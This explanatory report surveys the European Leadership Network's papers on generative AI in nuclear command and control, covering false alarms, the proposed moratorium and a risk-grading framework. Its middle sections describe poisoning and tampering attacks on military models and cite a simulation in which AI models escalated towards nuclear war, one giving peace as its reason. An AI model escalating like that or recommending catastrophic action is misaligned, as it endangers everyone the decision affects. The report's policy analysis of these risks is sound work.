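# The European Leadership Network's arguments on generative AI in nuclear decision-making

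## Nuclear command systems, generative AI and the ELN papers

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. Computers have been part of NC3 since the Cold War. Several nuclear-armed states are now modernising their ageing systems. Their plans have started a debate about whether NC3 should use newer forms of artificial intelligence (AI), including the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

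The European Leadership Network (ELN), a think tank, has published papers on generative AI in nuclear decision-making since 2023. The researcher Alice Saltini wrote most of them. She argues that current models are too unreliable, and too hard to explain, to inform decisions about nuclear weapons. In 2023 she called for a moratorium, an agreed pause on putting the riskiest models into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In 2025 she called for risk thresholds, levels of assessed risk above which a state would not use a system in a given role. Other specialists disagree. Some expect careful use of AI in supporting roles to make nuclear forces safer, and others think a pause would not address much of the danger.

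### From a warning to an order

Governments keep most details of NC3 secret, but the United States has published more than the others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) describes US NC3 as a "system of systems", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Research Service also cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

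Early warning begins when infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine after launch. Radars then follow the missile once it rises above their horizon. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, divides early warning into detection, warning and attack characterisation (judging what kind of attack is under way). In the United States, a single warning and assessment system at the Cheyenne Mountain Complex in Colorado collates reports from sensors on land and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Officers vet the warning and, if they cannot dismiss it, inform military and political leaders.

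A leader then has to choose, possibly within minutes of the alert, as Pogrebna and Paul (2026) point out in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*. In the United States only the president can order a launch. Decision support, which belongs to this stage, covers systems that process incoming signals, suggest courses of action or offer targeting options to the people deciding. If the president gives the order, secure communications carry it to bombers, submarines and missiles in silos.

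Saltini (2023) found that all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) see value in AI for early warning and decision support. The boundary of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is unclear, and Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, adds that systems adjacent to NC3 can also affect escalation. For instance, an intelligence tool that analyses satellite photographs may be outside NC3 but still influence what a warning officer expects to see.

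The standard example of a person overruling a warning system dates from 26 September 1983. In a bunker near Moscow, computers linked to the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites indicated that one American intercontinental missile was on its way, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the alarm was false. He expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles, he did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight on high clouds, in a rare alignment with the satellites' orbits, had in fact triggered the alarm.

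The Nuclear Threat Initiative's short account *The Man Who Saved the World* suggests that Petrov's decision may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. That depends on whether Soviet leaders would have launched on warning alone, which is doubtful because Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Petrov's superiors would also have had to believe the alarm. The case is instructive even without the larger claim. Petrov's reasons for doubt came from outside the system that raised the alarm: a belief about how an enemy would attack, some knowledge of the equipment's record, and a second kind of sensor. The false alarm also came from 1980s technology, so the problem predates deep learning by decades.

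Cold War automation generally left room for this sort of doubt. The United States and the Soviet Union both automated the logistics of launch orders, the targeting and guidance of missiles, and part of early warning. Automated early warning was meant to get radar data to decision-makers quickly, giving them more time to deliberate. As Saltini recounts, the systems mainly passed information to officers, who then had to assess whether the other side had launched or was preparing to. Both governments soon found that the systems were prone to false alarms, and they kept people to verify the data and make the final decision. They generally considered automated command workable only where human leaders were physically unable to act.

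### Rules, neural networks and language models

The software of that period followed rules that people had written. For example, a hypothetical warning program might raise an alarm whenever two sensors report an object above a certain speed on a certain path. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that such systems make consistent, replicable decisions because they apply the same rules every time. An engineer can trace an error to the rule that caused it. The systems are weak in situations that the rules do not cover. In NC3, they suit tasks with predictable inputs and outputs, such as guidance or launch-order planning.

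A machine learning program finds correlations in the many examples engineers give it, instead of following hand-written rules. Early versions could handle only a narrow set of problems. Deep learning, the form behind most recent progress, uses artificial neurons arranged in many layers. Each connection between neurons has a numerical weight, and training adjusts these weights until the network's outputs fit the examples. The largest models have billions or even trillions of weights. Because no one chooses them individually, even the developers have trouble working out how a model got from an input to an output.

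Saltini lists several possible uses of deep learning in NC3: finding signs of launch preparations in satellite images, telling one type of attack from another, combining data from military and civilian sensors, and perhaps tracking submarines. Most of these are recognition tasks, in which the model sorts an image or a signal into a category. They appeal to military staffs because the volume of sensor data keeps growing while the time to review it does not.

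An LLM is a deep-learning model that works on text. Software first breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a sequence, and its weights are adjusted to make the correct token more likely. A mechanism called attention lets it focus on the parts of the preceding text most relevant to the prediction. With enough text and computing power, this training produces models that write fluently and can perform many different tasks. LLMs are a form of generative AI, the branch of deep learning that produces new content, whereas a classifier labels existing content.

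There is little obvious reason to use an LLM to watch for missile plumes. More plausible uses are closer to the decision, such as summarising intelligence reports, describing a developing situation or comparing possible responses. It is unclear whether any government intends to use LLMs in these ways. In 2023 the five states were already debating generative AI for their armed forces, but Saltini observed that the debate did not specifically mention nuclear weapons, and cautioned against treating this as evidence either way.

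The distinction matters for reading the ELN papers because they focus on different kinds of AI. Saltini's first commentary concerns neural networks in general and opens with a scenario about a missile-detection model. The later report singles out LLMs as an exceptional risk, and the 2025 brief treats them as the leading example of deep learning. Findings about chatbots inventing facts do not automatically apply to networks that classify radar returns, or vice versa. Participants in the workshops behind the 2023 report remarked on how unsure even the arms control community was about what AI is and how its different types would affect NC3.

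Much of this debate concerns what states might do, because there is little public evidence of their actual plans. For the 2023 report, the ELN commissioned non-governmental experts to survey the literature on China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, and Saltini covered the United States using open documents. Official Chinese sources name command and decision-making as major areas of interest for military AI. The Russian survey drew only on the expert community, some of whom say AI is already used for everyday decision support and for managing combat operations. In the 2025 brief, Saltini judged the United States the most open of the five on this topic, but still found no official American source that tied the role of AI specifically to the nuclear domain. Updated NC3 systems may already contain machine learning of an unknown type.

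### The ELN and its papers

The European Leadership Network, founded in 2011, is a charity registered in England and Wales, with more than 450 "past, present and future European leaders" from politics, diplomacy, the armed forces and business as members. Barack Obama's 2009 speech in Prague on nuclear disarmament originally inspired it, though the ELN soon took up other threats to European security. It is a small organisation, with an income of about £1.27 million in the year to February 2025, almost all from donations and legacies, according to the Charity Commission's *European Leadership Network* entry. In March 2025 Russia's prosecutor general declared it an "undesirable organisation", which exposes Russians who work with it to prosecution. This is a real handicap because the ELN wants to bring together experts from all five nuclear-weapon states.

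The ELN states on its page for Saltini's 2025 brief that as an institution it "holds no formal policy positions" and that the opinions are the author's. Its page for the 2023 report has a similar disclaimer. The ELN therefore has no policy on AI in NC3, only a set of papers with named authors and different sponsors. The papers grew out of a project the ELN had been running since 2020 on how several new technologies together affect nuclear decisions. The ELN's *Nuclear and New Technologies* page lists the German Federal Foreign Office and several foundations as the project's funders.

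The first paper is a commentary dated 28 July 2023, whose title calls for an urgent moratorium on AI in nuclear decision-making. In it, Saltini, then on the ELN's staff, urged the nine nuclear-armed states to keep neural networks out of critical NC3 systems for the time being, and suggested that talks could begin at that year's preparatory meeting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ELN also published the commentary in *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times* (2023), a volume for that meeting by Kobieracki, Biontino and colleagues.

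The longer report followed on 13 November 2023. In it Saltini compared the views of the five nuclear-weapon states and outlined a framework for grading the risk of different AI models. The US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance supported the project, so one of the five governments under study helped to pay for the research. The ELN launched the report jointly with the Arms Control Association, a Washington group, whose event page, *The Risks That AI Poses for Nuclear Decision-Making* (2023), also records the sponsorship. The project consisted of literature surveys and two workshops. The second workshop included two tabletop exercises and brought together analysts, defence practitioners and people from industry from all five states. The report is therefore a good source on what informed people thought in 2023, but a weaker one on how any particular model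 performs, for which it relies on other research.

The policy brief of 11 February 2025 is shorter and has a different audience, the EU. Saltini wrote it with EU funding for a seminar of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of think tanks. Saltini recommends that the EU lead an international dialogue on AI and nuclear risk, bring the subject into the Non-Proliferation Treaty framework, and commission research on which applications are dangerous. In January, SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, had published a compendium of the seminar briefs with a section on the same subject.

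By then Saltini had left the ELN. The brief lists her as a former policy fellow and a non-resident expert at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The ELN's page for the brief also lists an advisory post, which has since ended, at the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that produced the NC3 primer. According to her ELN profile, she is now a senior research lead at the Rhode Island School of Design and a research fellow at the University of Pisa, and keeps the James Martin Center role.

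Other people wrote the ELN's later papers. On 27 February 2026 the ELN published the report on human bias by Pogrebna, a behavioural data scientist, and Paul, an ELN senior policy fellow. The German Federal Foreign Office funded the report. Pogrebna and Paul describe a workshop in which participants worked through a simulated nuclear crisis and tended to trust AI output when it agreed with what they already thought. In July 2026 Nikita Gryazin, an ELN policy fellow, argued in *Beyond the Rome Declaration* for measures that give leaders more time in a crisis, such as hotlines and lower alert levels.

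The ELN is also a partner in Firebreaks, a project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to draw up specific safeguards for AI in nuclear operations. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funds the project. The partners plan to test their proposals on the American case first. According to its *Firebreaks* page, the ELN will use its European contacts in the second phase to find out whether the same safeguards would suit other nuclear powers.

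## Why the ELN papers judge these models unfit for nuclear roles

### The Taipei 2029 scenario

Saltini opened the July 2023 commentary with a fictional crisis in 2029, during a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. For four years the United States has relied on a deep-learning model to detect missile launches. Engineers trained the model on synthetic data from simulations, and it has detected test launches with perfect accuracy. One day it reports a barrage of JL-3s, which are Chinese submarine-launched missiles. An operator assesses the warning but has no time to verify it, and the United States launches a counterattack. Some people later blame the false alarm on an unusual mix of a routine submarine surfacing drill and odd atmospheric conditions, but nobody can establish why the model raised it.

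The model's perfect record on test launches leads people to trust it. That record is good evidence that the model rarely misses a missile, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often the model reports a missile when there is none.

The model then receives a signal unlike anything in its training data. A typical classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed set of categories, so it still labels this one, sometimes with a high score. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives a simpler example, a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In Saltini's story, the model produces a false detection that looks to the operator just like a true one.

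If a model's output is wrong, leaders have no time to check it. According to the National Security Archive, American early-warning satellites of the Cold War gave 25 to 30 minutes' notice of an attack, but leaders could not count on that much if the missiles came from submarines. Engineers cannot correct the fault afterwards either, because there is no explanation of how the model produced the output. A promise of human control would not help, since all of this can happen with a person in the loop throughout.

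As a forecast, the scenario omits an existing safeguard. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes "dual phenomenology", the American requirement that two different information sources, mainly infrared satellites and radar, confirm an incoming missile before a retaliatory strike. US Strategic Command also uses the rule to judge how serious a possible missile event is, according to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16, Missile EW and NC3*. For the Taipei disaster to happen, the United States would have to abandon this rule, run out of time to apply it, or pass the data from both sources through the same model.

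The scenario also requires a leader who is willing to launch before any warhead lands. In the November 2023 report, Saltini argues that AI could make this willingness more common, because states that fear losing their nuclear forces to a rival's AI-guided conventional weapons may decide to launch on warning.

The false detection is the most realistic part. On 3 October 1979, a US radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. In 1960, a radar in Greenland had produced a false warning from echoes off the moon. Neither these alarms nor the Soviet one of 1983 involved deep learning, so Saltini has to show that deep learning would make an old problem worse, and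 most of the technical argument addresses this point.

### Hallucination in two senses

The 2023 commentary lists hallucination, opacity, vulnerability to cyberattack and the scarcity of real data as technical limits. Saltini and Pan (2024) replaced data scarcity with misalignment in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, and the 2025 brief has the same four limits as their paper.

Saltini uses "hallucination" to mean that a model confidently produces something its training data do not support. Examples include a chatbot making up facts about a historical event, and an image model detecting an object that is not there or labeling a dog as a cat. In NC3, a model might mistake a strange atmospheric effect for incoming missiles, or incoming missiles for a meteor.

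The first example, hallucination, follows from the way LLMs predict text, since a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. In a note to the 2025 brief, Saltini writes that hallucinations are therefore not necessarily malfunctions. LLMs are statistical models of how words go together, and the real world does not follow the smooth probability distributions they learn. Saltini concludes that LLMs are badly suited to uses that could affect nuclear decisions. An LLM summarising intelligence reports during a crisis might, for instance, add that the enemy has begun dispersing its mobile missiles, although none of the reports mentions this, and the sentence would read just like the accurate ones around it.

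A missile detector that raises a false alarm has a different fault. In a simple design, the network scores each signal and sounds an alarm when the score passes a cut-off. Engineers can measure its errors on signals they have already identified. To reduce false alarms, they can raise the cut-off, though the system will then miss more real missiles. They can also add confusing signals to the training data or require another sensor to agree.

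Developers cannot set a comparable cut-off for invented sentences, so they make the LLM work from supplied documents and cite a passage for each statement. Someone then has to check those passages, which takes time that is scarce in a nuclear crisis.

SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) uses the older terms, warning that greater reliance on AI may bring risks of false positives and false negatives. These terms suit early warning better than "hallucination" because they distinguish a false alarm from a missed attack. The ELN papers use "hallucination" for both errors and for invented text.

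A confident wrong output is dangerous whatever causes it, so the loose usage does not defeat Saltini's argument. But it weakens the support for some of the claims, because an explanation based on word statistics does not apply to a network that sorts radar returns. Saltini gives no error rates for either kind of model.

### Scarce data and tampering

No large nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so engineers training a network to detect one would have to rely heavily on simulation, although it could learn something from test launches and space launches. A simulation contains its designers' assumptions about how bright a rocket's exhaust looks through cloud, how many missiles an enemy would fire, and what the enemy's submarines would do beforehand. The network fits these assumptions as closely as it would fit facts, and testing it on more attacks simulated with the same assumptions cannot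 reveal which ones are wrong.

Saltini makes this point only briefly, adding that imperfect data also worsen hallucination and tampering. The point deserves more weight, particularly for decision support, because a model that recommends responses to a nuclear attack would have no real cases to learn from. The programmers of rule-based systems also lacked real cases, but they had to write their assumptions down as rules, which a reviewer could read and dispute.

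*Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) examines how adversaries could tamper with a model. They could corrupt its training data so that it learns a wrong pattern, or alter the data a finished model receives so that it misreads them, for example by disguising a mobile missile launcher in drone imagery. Other attacks extract information about the model, which helps the attacker find further weaknesses. Programmers can often fix a security flaw in conventional software by finding and rewriting the faulty code, but neural networks are harder to repair. Saltini notes that making a model more resilient often reduces its performance and may create new weaknesses.

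An attacker could lead leaders to wrongly perceive an imminent threat by compromising an intelligence or surveillance system that feeds NC3, without breaking into NC3 itself. Saltini also describes a less direct scenario, in which an attack sets off failures across networked conventional forces and a state considers a limited nuclear strike as its last means of restoring deterrence.

Some of this is overstated. Saltini writes that one tampered data point can compromise a system, and that attackers often need less expertise and money than the people who build the models. Both claims may be true of commercial models that anyone can query, but they are less convincing for a classified warning system, because an attacker would first have to reach its sensors and training data. They apply better to the intelligence tools outside NC3, some of which use commercial software or public data.

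### Opacity and misalignment

A network's weights do not show why it classified a signal as a missile, so the operator cannot find out during a crisis why it raised an alarm. After a false alarm, engineers cannot be sure they have removed the cause, so the error could recur the next day.

Officials could identify the causes of the American false warnings of 1979 and 1980 and work on preventing a repeat. Someone had mistakenly used a nuclear exercise tape on a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and worn-out computer chips caused other alarms, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. Even so, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable, and relied on "human safeguards" to keep them from getting out of control. Saltini worries that an opaque model would weaken both protections, since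 engineers could not trace the fault and officers could not question the result.

In the 2025 brief, Saltini acknowledges that methods for making models interpretable exist but argues that they reduce performance, so a more capable model tends to be less transparent. This fits models that engineers deliberately keep simple enough to follow. It fits less well with mechanistic interpretability, the method named in the brief, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer an existing network. Examining a network does not reduce its performance, but researchers still understand only parts of what they find.

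How much opacity matters depends on the task. Saltini contrasts strategic decisions with routing messages through a communications network, where an unexplained output would do little harm. People also rely on many instruments they cannot explain, usually because long experience has shown that they work. Early warning of nuclear attack does not offer that kind of experience, so people need some other reason to trust a system used for it. This is the best justification for demanding explanations, although Saltini does not draw the connection.

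Misalignment means that a model's outputs do not serve the goals or values of the people using it. It can arise because training improves a model's score on some measure, and no measure captures everything its users care about. For example, a model asked for the quickest way to end a crisis might recommend a disarming strike. In the 2025 brief, Saltini cites a simulation in which five AI models tended to escalate, and one of them gave peace as its reason for moving towards nuclear war.

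In a note to the brief, Saltini points out that the researchers tested the models "out of the box". She thinks further training could probably stop them from behaving this way by default, though it would be hard to predict their behaviour in unusual situations. The simulation is therefore evidence only of a possible fault, and it is much more relevant to decision support than to early warning, because a network that only classifies radar returns does not recommend anything.

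### Operators under pressure

Saltini does not expect the people in the loop to catch these errors reliably. They may accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias) or disregard output they should heed (the trust gap). Saltini and Pan point out that either can distort a decision even when the AI works as intended. According to the 2023 report, all five nuclear-weapon states acknowledge the danger that operators will trust bad data too readily.

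The two errors are hard to reduce together. Officers taught to doubt the machine will question more false alarms, but also more true ones. They would do better to vary their trust from case to case, but for that they need to know when the system is likely to be wrong. The technical flaws Saltini identifies make this difficult. A model that sounds equally confident about familiar and unfamiliar inputs gives officers no help, and its opacity prevents them from working it out for themselves.

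Speed adds to the problem. Saltini argues that operators may become passive observers if a system processes data and proposes actions faster than they can follow. They would still have formal authority but no realistic way to intervene, especially if the system seemed to have better information than they did. The 2025 brief cites Lavender, an Israeli targeting system whose human reviewers reportedly served as a "rubber stamp". Lavender is an imperfect guide to nuclear decisions, because a warning of nuclear attack would be rare and would have the full attention of senior officers.

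Later ELN work has made the human argument less one-sided. Pogrebna and Paul call AI a "bias modulator" because in their workshop it sometimes reinforced overconfidence and sometimes exposed hidden assumptions. In an ELN commentary of July 2026, Gryazin wrote that decision-makers must at least know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and keep the authority and time to disregard it. The operator in the Taipei scenario knows that the warning comes from AI, but has no time or means to challenge it.

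### How much an alarm is worth

Saltini's papers do not calculate how likely an alarm is to be real, but an invented example shows why even very rare errors matter. Suppose a warning system screens 10,000 events a year, such as rocket launches, fires and meteors. The chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and the system detects 99% of real attacks. It also raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, which would be excellent accuracy in most other fields.

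In an average year, this system produces 0.1 false alarms (10,000 ÷ 100,000) and 0.00099 true ones (0.001 × 0.99). The chance that a given alarm is real is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms:

0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.1) ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

If the system's false alarm rate were a hundred times lower, at one per 10 million events, it would produce 0.001 false alarms a year. Because attacks are so rare, an alarm would still be real only about half the time.

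A second sensor of a different kind, such as a radar, can check what a satellite has reported. If the radar confirmed 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirmed 1% of false alarms, and its errors were unrelated to the satellite's, its agreement would be strong evidence of an attack. A second display that draws on the same AI would add no evidence, because it would repeat the first answer whether right or wrong.

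| | One false alarm per 100,000 events | One false alarm per 10 million events |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 10 years | 1,000 years |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 1% | 50% |
| The same, if an independent sensor agrees | 49% | 99% |
| The same, if a sensor fed by the same AI agrees | 1% | 50% |

Agreement between two sensors is much weaker evidence of an attack if some of their false alarms share a cause. Suppose that one false alarm in ten has a cause that triggers both sensors, such as a corrupted data feed or a mistake in the simulations used to train both. At one false alarm per 100,000 events, agreement between the sensors would then mean an 8% chance of a real attack, compared with 49% if the sensors were fully independent. This is a good reason to want separate warning systems that do not all rely on the same AI data, as participants in the 2023 workshops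 did.

Past false alarms also support the case for a second sensor. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four incidents in which a warning system malfunctioned or misread something harmless. In three of them, officials decided not to respond when satellites showed no sign of an attack.

The same invented figures show that the perfect record in the Taipei scenario is weak evidence of reliability. Over four years the system would screen 40,000 events. With one false alarm per 100,000 events, it would have about a two-in-three chance of producing no false alarms in that time, even though 99% of its alarms would be false in the long run. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no worse than one per 10 million, engineers would need about 30 million events in a row without a false alarm, which would take 3,000 years of operation. They could simulate that many events much sooner,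 but the result would be only as reliable as the simulation. No officer would see enough alarms to learn from experience how far to trust them.

The example simplifies by using the same chance of attack for every year, although the danger is far greater in a war like the one Saltini describes. If the chance in such a year were 1 in 10, an alarm from the system with one false alarm per 100,000 events would be real about half the time. The example also treats false alarms as random, but they are likely to cluster in unusual conditions, such as the submarine drills, jamming and odd flight paths that wars bring. If these made false alarms ten times as common, the chance that the alarm was real would drop to 9%, and an officer in a crisis would not know which figure to use.

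The same arithmetic applies to a 1970s radar, and it would favour a neural network that produced fewer false alarms than the software it replaced without missing more attacks. It counts against deep learning only when combined with Saltini's other premises: that engineers cannot establish the error rate in advance, that they cannot reliably find the cause of an error, and that several systems may share an unnoticed fault. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but better average performance does not by itself answer these points, because the dangerous cases are rare.

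Saltini and Pan extend this kind of reasoning from false alarms to accidental launches. They propose an event tree, a diagram that begins with a fault and branches at each safeguard. It might start with hallucinated threat data. Redundant systems may correct the data automatically, or operators may check them against the original source. If both safeguards fail, the false threat becomes the basis for strike recommendations. As an example of a safety goal, they suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. To meet this goal with the invented example's 0.1 false alarms a year, the safeguards could all fail together in no more than one in a million false alarms. Analysts can calculate this combined failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of the separate safeguards, but only if the safeguards fail independently.

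### Benefits the papers concede

In the November 2023 report, Saltini describes advanced models as "largely unfit (as is)" for critical decision-making and support. That wording allows that the models could improve or be used for less critical work. Saltini accepts that AI could help nuclear forces vet possible launches faster, monitor equipment, strengthen cyber defences, and reduce mistakes caused by human bias or fatigue. Faster analysis might also calm a crisis by clarifying an ambiguous situation, but only if the system were reliable and transparent, and current systems are neither.

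The 2025 brief is more specific about where AI could be useful. Saltini favours narrow functions designed with redundancy and oversight, so that the wider system keeps working if the AI fails. In early warning, a vision model would be very risky without an independent check, but it might be beneficial as one of several sources, provided engineers had largely dealt with its hallucinations and vulnerability to cyberattack.

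The other main concession is that generative AI could be useful in training and war gaming. Saltini suggests that hallucinations could even be an advantage there, because they would confront officers with situations no planner had thought of, but acknowledges that such scenarios would not always be realistic. Instructors would have to review them, since officers who rehearse against an implausible enemy may carry the wrong expectations into a real crisis. Still, people have time to notice and discuss errors in an exercise.

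Saltini fears that states, attracted by AI and afraid of falling behind a rival, will adopt systems before verifying them. The brief's test for any use is that a failure of the AI should never have catastrophic consequences. In early warning, engineers can help meet this test with an independent sensor and a rule that nobody acts without its confirmation. It is much less clear what could independently check a model that summarises a crisis or ranks a president's options. Another LLM may have learned from much the same text, and a human analyst who went back to the original reports would need the time the model was supposed to save.

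## The proposed moratorium and the framework for grading risk

Saltini's account of the dangers stayed much the same between 2023 and 2025, but her proposed remedy changed. In July 2023 she asked nuclear-armed states to temporarily keep all neural networks out of critical NC3 systems. By November she had narrowed the request to high-risk models in the most sensitive roles. In February 2025 she asked for risk thresholds, in a brief that does not use the word "moratorium". Both later proposals require a way to grade AI systems by risk, which she sketched in the November report and left for others to complete.

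### Which systems and which states

The July commentary has the widest scope, because neural networks include both an LLM that proposes a nuclear strike and a small program that predicts when a pump in a missile silo will fail. Only rule-based software and other older methods would be exempt. Saltini did not define "critical" NC3 systems, and in several places referred to NC3 as a whole instead.

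A rule this broad is easy to state. Governments would only have to establish whether software contains a neural network, without debating how dangerous it is. But they would also give up some low-risk uses, including several that Saltini concedes have benefits.

In the November report, Saltini proposed a pause on "cutting-edge deep learning models", particularly LLMs and other foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The pause would apply only in the areas of NC3 where integration is riskiest. The executive summary omits this limit and refers only to a moratorium on high-risk models. Under the narrower version, a state could still use an LLM to sort maintenance records.

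The commentary calls for a moratorium "ideally by all nine nuclear-armed states", but because some of them are reluctant even to discuss arms control, Saltini wanted at least the five nuclear-weapon states to start talking. The November report, which studied only those five, proposes a moratorium only for them. This excludes India and Pakistan, whose missiles could reach each other within minutes.

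Both papers concern the integration of new models, so it is unclear whether a state would have to remove a neural network it already uses. This could matter in practice, because *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a Federation of American Scientists memo to US agencies, states that American NC3 already uses simpler forms of AI in areas including early-warning sensors. The memo does not specify whether any of these are neural networks.

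Saltini expected governments to object that a pause would hold back a technology that could give them an advantage over their rivals. She answered that this rivalry pushes states to deploy systems too early. That is a good reason for all of them to pause together, but it is less persuasive to a government that doubts its rivals would comply. The moratorium on nuclear tests that Saltini cites as a precedent concerned explosions, which are much easier to detect than software.

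### When the pause would end

European Leadership Network (ELN) documents contain six versions of the condition for ending the moratorium, three of them in the July commentary. The last version in the table comes from a March 2024 event where Saltini presented the report. The ELN held the event with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.

| Where the condition appears | What would end the pause |
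|---|---|
| July 2023 commentary, opening | The technology is fully explainable and its limitations are solved |
| July 2023 commentary, middle | States have thoroughly explored and mitigated the risks, and formal regulations exist |
| July 2023 commentary, end | Robust criteria for deployment exist, or interpretability and reliability have improved substantially |
| November 2023 report | The models are entirely interpretable and their technological risks are solved |
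| ELN web page for the report | States have agreed on a comprehensive risk framework |
| March 2024 event | States have developed effective frameworks |

Full interpretability is probably out of reach for LLMs in the foreseeable future. In the 2025 brief, Saltini writes that people can follow only a few parts of the path from a model's input to its output. It is also unclear what would count as success, since researchers might one day trace every step of a model's computation without producing anything a duty officer could use in the few minutes after an alarm. A state could meet the condition by choosing a much simpler model, but the moratorium would still apply to the models that worry Saltini most.

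The demand that developers solve the technological risks is even stricter. Saltini attributes hallucinations to the statistical nature of LLMs, which implies that better models would make fewer errors but still make some. No complex software is completely secure against attack either, including the conventional software that NC3 uses now. Read literally, the conditions in the November report would make the moratorium permanent. There may be a good case for permanently keeping LLMs out of some nuclear roles, but governments would judge that proposal differently from a request to wait.

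"Substantial improvements" has the opposite weakness. Saltini gave no baseline or measure, so a government eager to deploy a model could declare the condition met whenever it liked. It could already point to large gains in reliability since 2023, though it would find it harder to show comparable progress in interpretability.

The condition on the ELN's page for Saltini's report, an agreed risk framework, is the most achievable because governments could negotiate one without a scientific breakthrough. They had not done so by the end of 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) reports that policy, military and technology specialists at an April 2025 workshop found that no existing framework credibly addresses how to certify and verify military AI, "much less for NC3". The wording from the March 2024 event does not mention agreement, so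 taken literally it would let each state write its own framework and then end its own pause.

Governments in a hurry could agree on a weak framework. The moratorium would also apply only to high-risk models, and states need some kind of framework to identify those before it can begin. They could start with a rough list, such as LLMs that recommend responses to an attack, and replace it later with a more careful method. Saltini's framework is an early attempt at such a method.

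### How the framework grades a system

Saltini divides the risks of an AI system into technological risks, which come from the model itself, and integration risks, which come from where and how a state uses it. She designed the framework to be "model agnostic", so that assessors could also apply it to future kinds of AI with similar weaknesses. This is an advantage over a list of banned technologies, which might be out of date within a few years.

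There are five technological measures:

- Transparency: how well people can understand the way a model reaches its conclusions.
- Generalisability: how well the model adapts to different tasks, subjects and methods.
- Performance: how well it does its job, as measured by benchmarks (standard tests).
- Scalability: how far it improves, or at least keeps up its performance, with more data or computing power.
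- Reliability: how prone it is to hallucination, how vulnerable it is to cyberattack, and how well people can align it with human values and control its behaviour.

Greater transparency or reliability makes a system safer, but the effect of the other three measures is less obvious. Saltini associates them with higher risk because models that are larger, more versatile and better at their tasks bring new dangers and are often harder to understand. Yet a missile detector that performs better also makes fewer mistakes, and the report gives assessors no rule for deciding whether a good benchmark result should raise or lower the risk score. The measures also overlap. A model that often hallucinates will probably do badly on benchmarks too, so simply adding up the scores could count the same fault twice.

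Scalability is an odd thing to measure in an installed system, because a model does not grow unless someone replaces or retrains it. It could still help a state decide when to repeat an assessment. If an architecture changes a lot as it gets larger, a state should not assume that its approval of a small model covers a larger successor.

For integration risk, Saltini sorts the uses of AI in NC3 into four levels of impact:

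| Impact | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring the health of systems, choosing communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, strengthening cyber defences, logistics |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying preparations for a launch, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

The other measure of integration is autonomy, which has three levels. Light automation covers a single task. A semi-autonomous system does part of the work, but people must step in for crucial decisions. A fully autonomous system decides and operates without human intervention.

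The only example of very high impact is autonomous retaliation. According to Saltini's survey, open sources suggest that all five states already consider fully automating nuclear decisions unacceptable. If the moratorium's "highest integration risks" meant this level alone, it would prohibit only something that none of the five says it wants. To make much difference, the moratorium has to include the high-impact level too. States are likely to resist this because that level includes uses that interest them, such as suggesting courses of action and identifying launch preparations.

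The framework's examples do not include missile detection, the model's task in the Taipei scenario. The closest example is the analysis of sensor data, which the framework rates as having only moderate impact, although a false detection starts a nuclear exchange in the scenario. An assessor could also put the same software at two different levels depending on how its owner describes it. For example, a model that examines satellite photographs of a missile base is analysing sensor data, but it may also be identifying preparations for a launch. Saltini describes opaque, hallucination-prone vision models as high-risk when a state uses them to analyse satellite images.

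Other specialists would assign different grades. In a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby describes using AI to improve decision-support tools as relatively low-risk and probably stabilising, but notes that it needs more technical research. In the Federation of American Scientists memo, the stakes are significantly higher for decision support and early warning than for modelling how warheads age. Part of the disagreement may be about words, because "decision support" can mean anything from a clearer map to a recommended strike. Governments would have to define the uses much more narrowly before they could compare grades.

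### How a scoring formula could decide what is banned

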